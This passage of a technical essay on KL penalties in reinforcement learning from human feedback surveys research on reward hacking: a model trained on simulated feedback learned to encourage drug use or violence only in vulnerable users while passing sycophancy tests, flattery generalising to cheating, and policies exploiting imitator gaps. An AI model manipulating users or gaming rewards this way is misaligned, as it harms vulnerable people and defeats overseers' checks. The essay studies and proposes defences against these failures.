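The theorems and the event bound show that harmful policies with a small KL exist, but not that training reaches them, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. Reinforcement learning can only reward an output that the policy samples, and an output with a probability of one in a million has only a 40% chance of appearing even once in 2,000 batches of 256 responses. The expected update towards a rare output is also roughly proportional to the output's current probability, so it is about a thousand times smaller at one in a million than at 0.1%.

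Kwa and colleagues accept part of this objection. The policies in their proof are only one of many families that score well, and with a fixed penalty they think it more likely that the reward and the KL both keep growing during training, which may allow real improvement. They expect worse results when a cap or a target holds the KL at a finite value. The policy can then raise its reward by making its occasional exploits more extreme, which adds little KL, and may give up quality elsewhere to offset that increase. They base this on a toy model with three adjustable quantities rather than on an experiment.

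Experiments on narrow behaviours weaken the objection. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist. Users whose traits marked them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence, while the others rewarded sensible advice.

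Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The starting model had been safety-trained and rarely behaved badly in this setting, and training explored only through random sampling. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training when all users were vulnerable. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

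This is the rare-prompt case from earlier, with ρ at 0.02. Even if the policy had gone from encouraging these users in one of every million responses to encouraging them in every response, the KL averaged over all users would have risen by only 0.28 nats. Williams and colleagues used simulated feedback that rewarded the harm directly, and the vulnerable users were easy to recognise from a cue. Their result shows that training produces narrow policies when it rewards them consistently. Prompts that occur 2% of the time also provide thousands of times more chances to learn than an output with a probability of one in a million.

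Training can also change behaviour that it never rewarded. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) cites an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which training on tasks with exploitable rewards generalised from flattering the user to more serious cheating. A policy might therefore learn to produce a rare output that it never sampled in training. None of these experiments measured a single output's probability rising from one in a million to one in a thousand, so the evidence is much stronger for rare prompts than for rare outputs on common prompts.

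### A reference that only imitates trusted people

A pretrained reference model only approximates the people whose writing it was trained to predict, though the argument so far has treated it as the standard of safe behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study what happens when those people are trustworthy but the reference only imitates them, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

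Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time because it cannot rule the action out. If the policy matches the imitator exactly, its KL from the imitator is zero. The imitator is also close to the people, with a KL(people‖imitator) of 0.005 nats. Yet the policy's KL from the people is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action that they never take.

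Their main theorem shows how a policy can exploit this gap. It uses an idealised imitator that averages the predictions of every possible program, giving shorter programs more weight. One of these programs behaves like the people being imitated until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the reward as well as it can. Until the event occurs, the program predicts as well as those people would, so the data doesn't reduce its weight. If the imitator gives the program a weight w, a policy that copies the program has a KL from the imitator of at most ln(1/w), however long it continues.

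The bound depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the new event, and on the imitator's predictions. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They acknowledge that no real model is an ideal imitator of this kind.

The researchers tested part of the argument on a real model. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model without instruction training, played a student in a conversation, and a policy trained from the same model played the teacher. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. The researchers could not find a fixed KL penalty that worked, so they used an architecture that held the policy to a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

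The policies learned to send empty messages, because an empty message from the teacher tended to draw an empty reply, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. The policy used most of its KL budget on the first few empty messages. After those, the reference model also predicted more empty messages, so continuing added almost no KL. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's transcripts to those of the 10-nat policies 84.7% of the time, and to those of the 20-nat policies 88.7% of the time.

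With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can always produce an outcome that the reference produces once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher stays silent throughout even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the policy was probably more than 10 nats from actual human behaviour. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the share of empty messages stayed the same or rose, although the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to look at the total KL.

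This result is a more direct answer to the objection about training than the other results, because ordinary reinforcement learning produced an unusual behaviour within a KL limit that was guaranteed to hold. However, the behaviour was harmless, and 10 nats is far above the KLs discussed at the start. Cohen and colleagues also ran only seven policies and excluded one that had learned too little.

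### Penalties that charge more for rare outputs

One remedy is to replace the KL with a measure that reacts more strongly to rare outputs. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_π[π/π_ref] − 1

If an event's probability moves from q to α, the chi-squared divergence is at least (α − q)²/(q(1 − q)). For an event with a starting probability of one in a million, the KL and chi-squared divergences compare as follows.

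| Policy probability | Least KL in nats | Least χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0059 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.082 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |

The comparison is fairer if both limits allow the same ordinary change. Moving the probability of a "yes" answer from 50% to 60% gives a KL of 0.02 and a χ² of 0.04. With those values as the limits, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to 0.29% under KL but only to 0.02% under χ².

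Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show that χ² also protects the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward on the reference's own behaviour. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference,

rise in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [rise in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The proxy combines the true reward with an error that is uncorrelated with it on the reference policy's behaviour. A policy can shift the average of that error by at most √χ² standard deviations. If the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward is 0.9, a rise of one standard deviation in the proxy guarantees a rise of at least 0.63 standard deviations in the true reward when χ² is 1, but does not guarantee any rise when χ² is 100.

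The same reasoning limits catastrophic Goodhart when the reward has finite variance. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the reward's standard deviation is 0.87, so raising the average reward by 15 requires a χ² of at least about 300 at any threshold, even though the KL can be made arbitrarily small.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties in RLHF, using a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The table gives the median over five random seeds at the best coefficient for each method.

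| Training | True reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Most of the benefit came from having any penalty. The χ² runs were more consistent, but their advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the spread of the KL runs. The test measured average reward, so it does not show whether χ² limited rare outputs better.

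For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing the situations that the trained and reference policies reach, as well as their individual choices. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses at each step kept a policy close to the reference in its choices but led to dangerous glucose levels. Training in that simulation improved on the reference when the penalty applied to differences in the distribution of states and actions reached, but not when it applied to differences in choices. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives a single reply. For longer tasks, the first requires training another network to estimate the divergence, which adds errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that the heavy-tail problem remains if the new measure is still a KL divergence.

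χ² does not remove the sampling problem. If a batch contains none of the rare outputs, its estimate of χ² is about −0.001, much like k1. When such an output does appear, its probability ratio can be enormous, so training becomes noisier. Their theorem suggests how large the penalty should be, but the value depends on r, which a developer cannot measure without the true reward.

A stricter alternative limits the ratio π/π_ref to some maximum C on every response, so no event can become more than C times as likely. Sampling 16 responses from the reference and keeping the one with the highest reward meets this limit with C = 16. A one-in-a-million output then stays below 16 in a million. The limit also slows learning, because a 2% success rate on a problem can rise to at most 32%. Enforcing the limit on each token works poorly for long responses, because the token ratios multiply.

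Cohen and colleagues show that limiting the total variation distance, the largest change in any event's probability, is worse than limiting the KL. Moving one percentage point of probability adds the same amount to this distance whether it goes to a common output or to one that the reference would never produce. The policy that maximizes reward under this limit therefore moves probability only to the actions with the highest reward, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

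### Limits on the reward, the prompt and the reference

Bounding the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, because no reward is then large enough to make an extremely rare exploit worthwhile, but rare outputs can still become common. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.1, the optimal policy can multiply an output's odds by 22,000. Limiting this factor to 10 would require a β of about 0.43.

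The bound must also apply to each response's reward. Kwa and colleagues show that if a developer bounds only the average reward, nearly all the best policies under heavy-tailed error are no more useful than the reference. Once the average is near its ceiling, the policy gains more by lowering its KL than by raising the reward further, and rare exploits let it keep the average high at a low KL. Bounding can also distort the task. In their example, a trading system's profits are heavy-tailed, and bounding the reward would make the system insensitive to very large gains and losses.

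A KL limit on every prompt would prevent a policy from reversing its behavior on a rare class of prompts. But the developer would need enough responses to each prompt to estimate its KL, and the estimates would not cover prompts absent from training. Burnwal and colleagues settled for an average KL in control tasks because of the large number of separate limits. A strict limit would also block changes that developers want. Raising refusals of a dangerous request from 50% to nearly 100% produces a KL of 0.69 nats on that request, far above a limit of 0.02.

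Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference instead. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. With high probability, the set includes an accurate model of the people, so a policy's KL from the imitator is at least as large as its KL from the people. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that the system asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models. Such a version would still need people on call, and it might limit how far the system could surpass human ability.

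### Estimating rare outputs directly

A developer who cares about a particular rare output can measure its probability instead of inferring a limit from the KL. Plain sampling, however, needs about 100 million responses to estimate a probability of one in a million to within 10%.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the rate of harmful answers with fewer samples. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample from it, and weight each harmful response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate of harmful answers. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and on their benchmarks they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with plain sampling.

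The method requires access to the model's activations, an automatic judge, and an unsafe version that fails in the same ways as the original. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm, the estimate will usually miss it. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. Harmless rewrites could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so Angell and colleagues fit a statistical model of extreme values to predict the risk on requests they had not tested.

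Other work addresses rare prompts instead of rare answers. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. Methods that searched for inputs triggering the token had the lowest average errors. Parulekar and Liu object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that this comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without the adjustment, the search methods often estimate zero for the rarest tokens because they find no input that triggers them.

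Parulekar and Liu instead break a rare event into a series of more likely steps. They find internal activations that come partway to producing the token, search similar activations for ones that come closer, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. They tested probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but only on transformers with one, two or four layers.

Their method was usually more accurate than the best earlier activation-based method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. In a safety check, an estimate that is too high leads to extra testing, while an estimate of zero could lead a developer to release a model that produces the output a thousand times a day.

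To find out what training changed, a developer needs the probability of harmful outputs under both the reference and the policy. Importance sampling can estimate both from one set of responses sampled from the unsafe version, because the developer can compute each response's probability under either model. This works only if the unsafe version can produce the harmful outputs of both models, including any that the policy learned during training.
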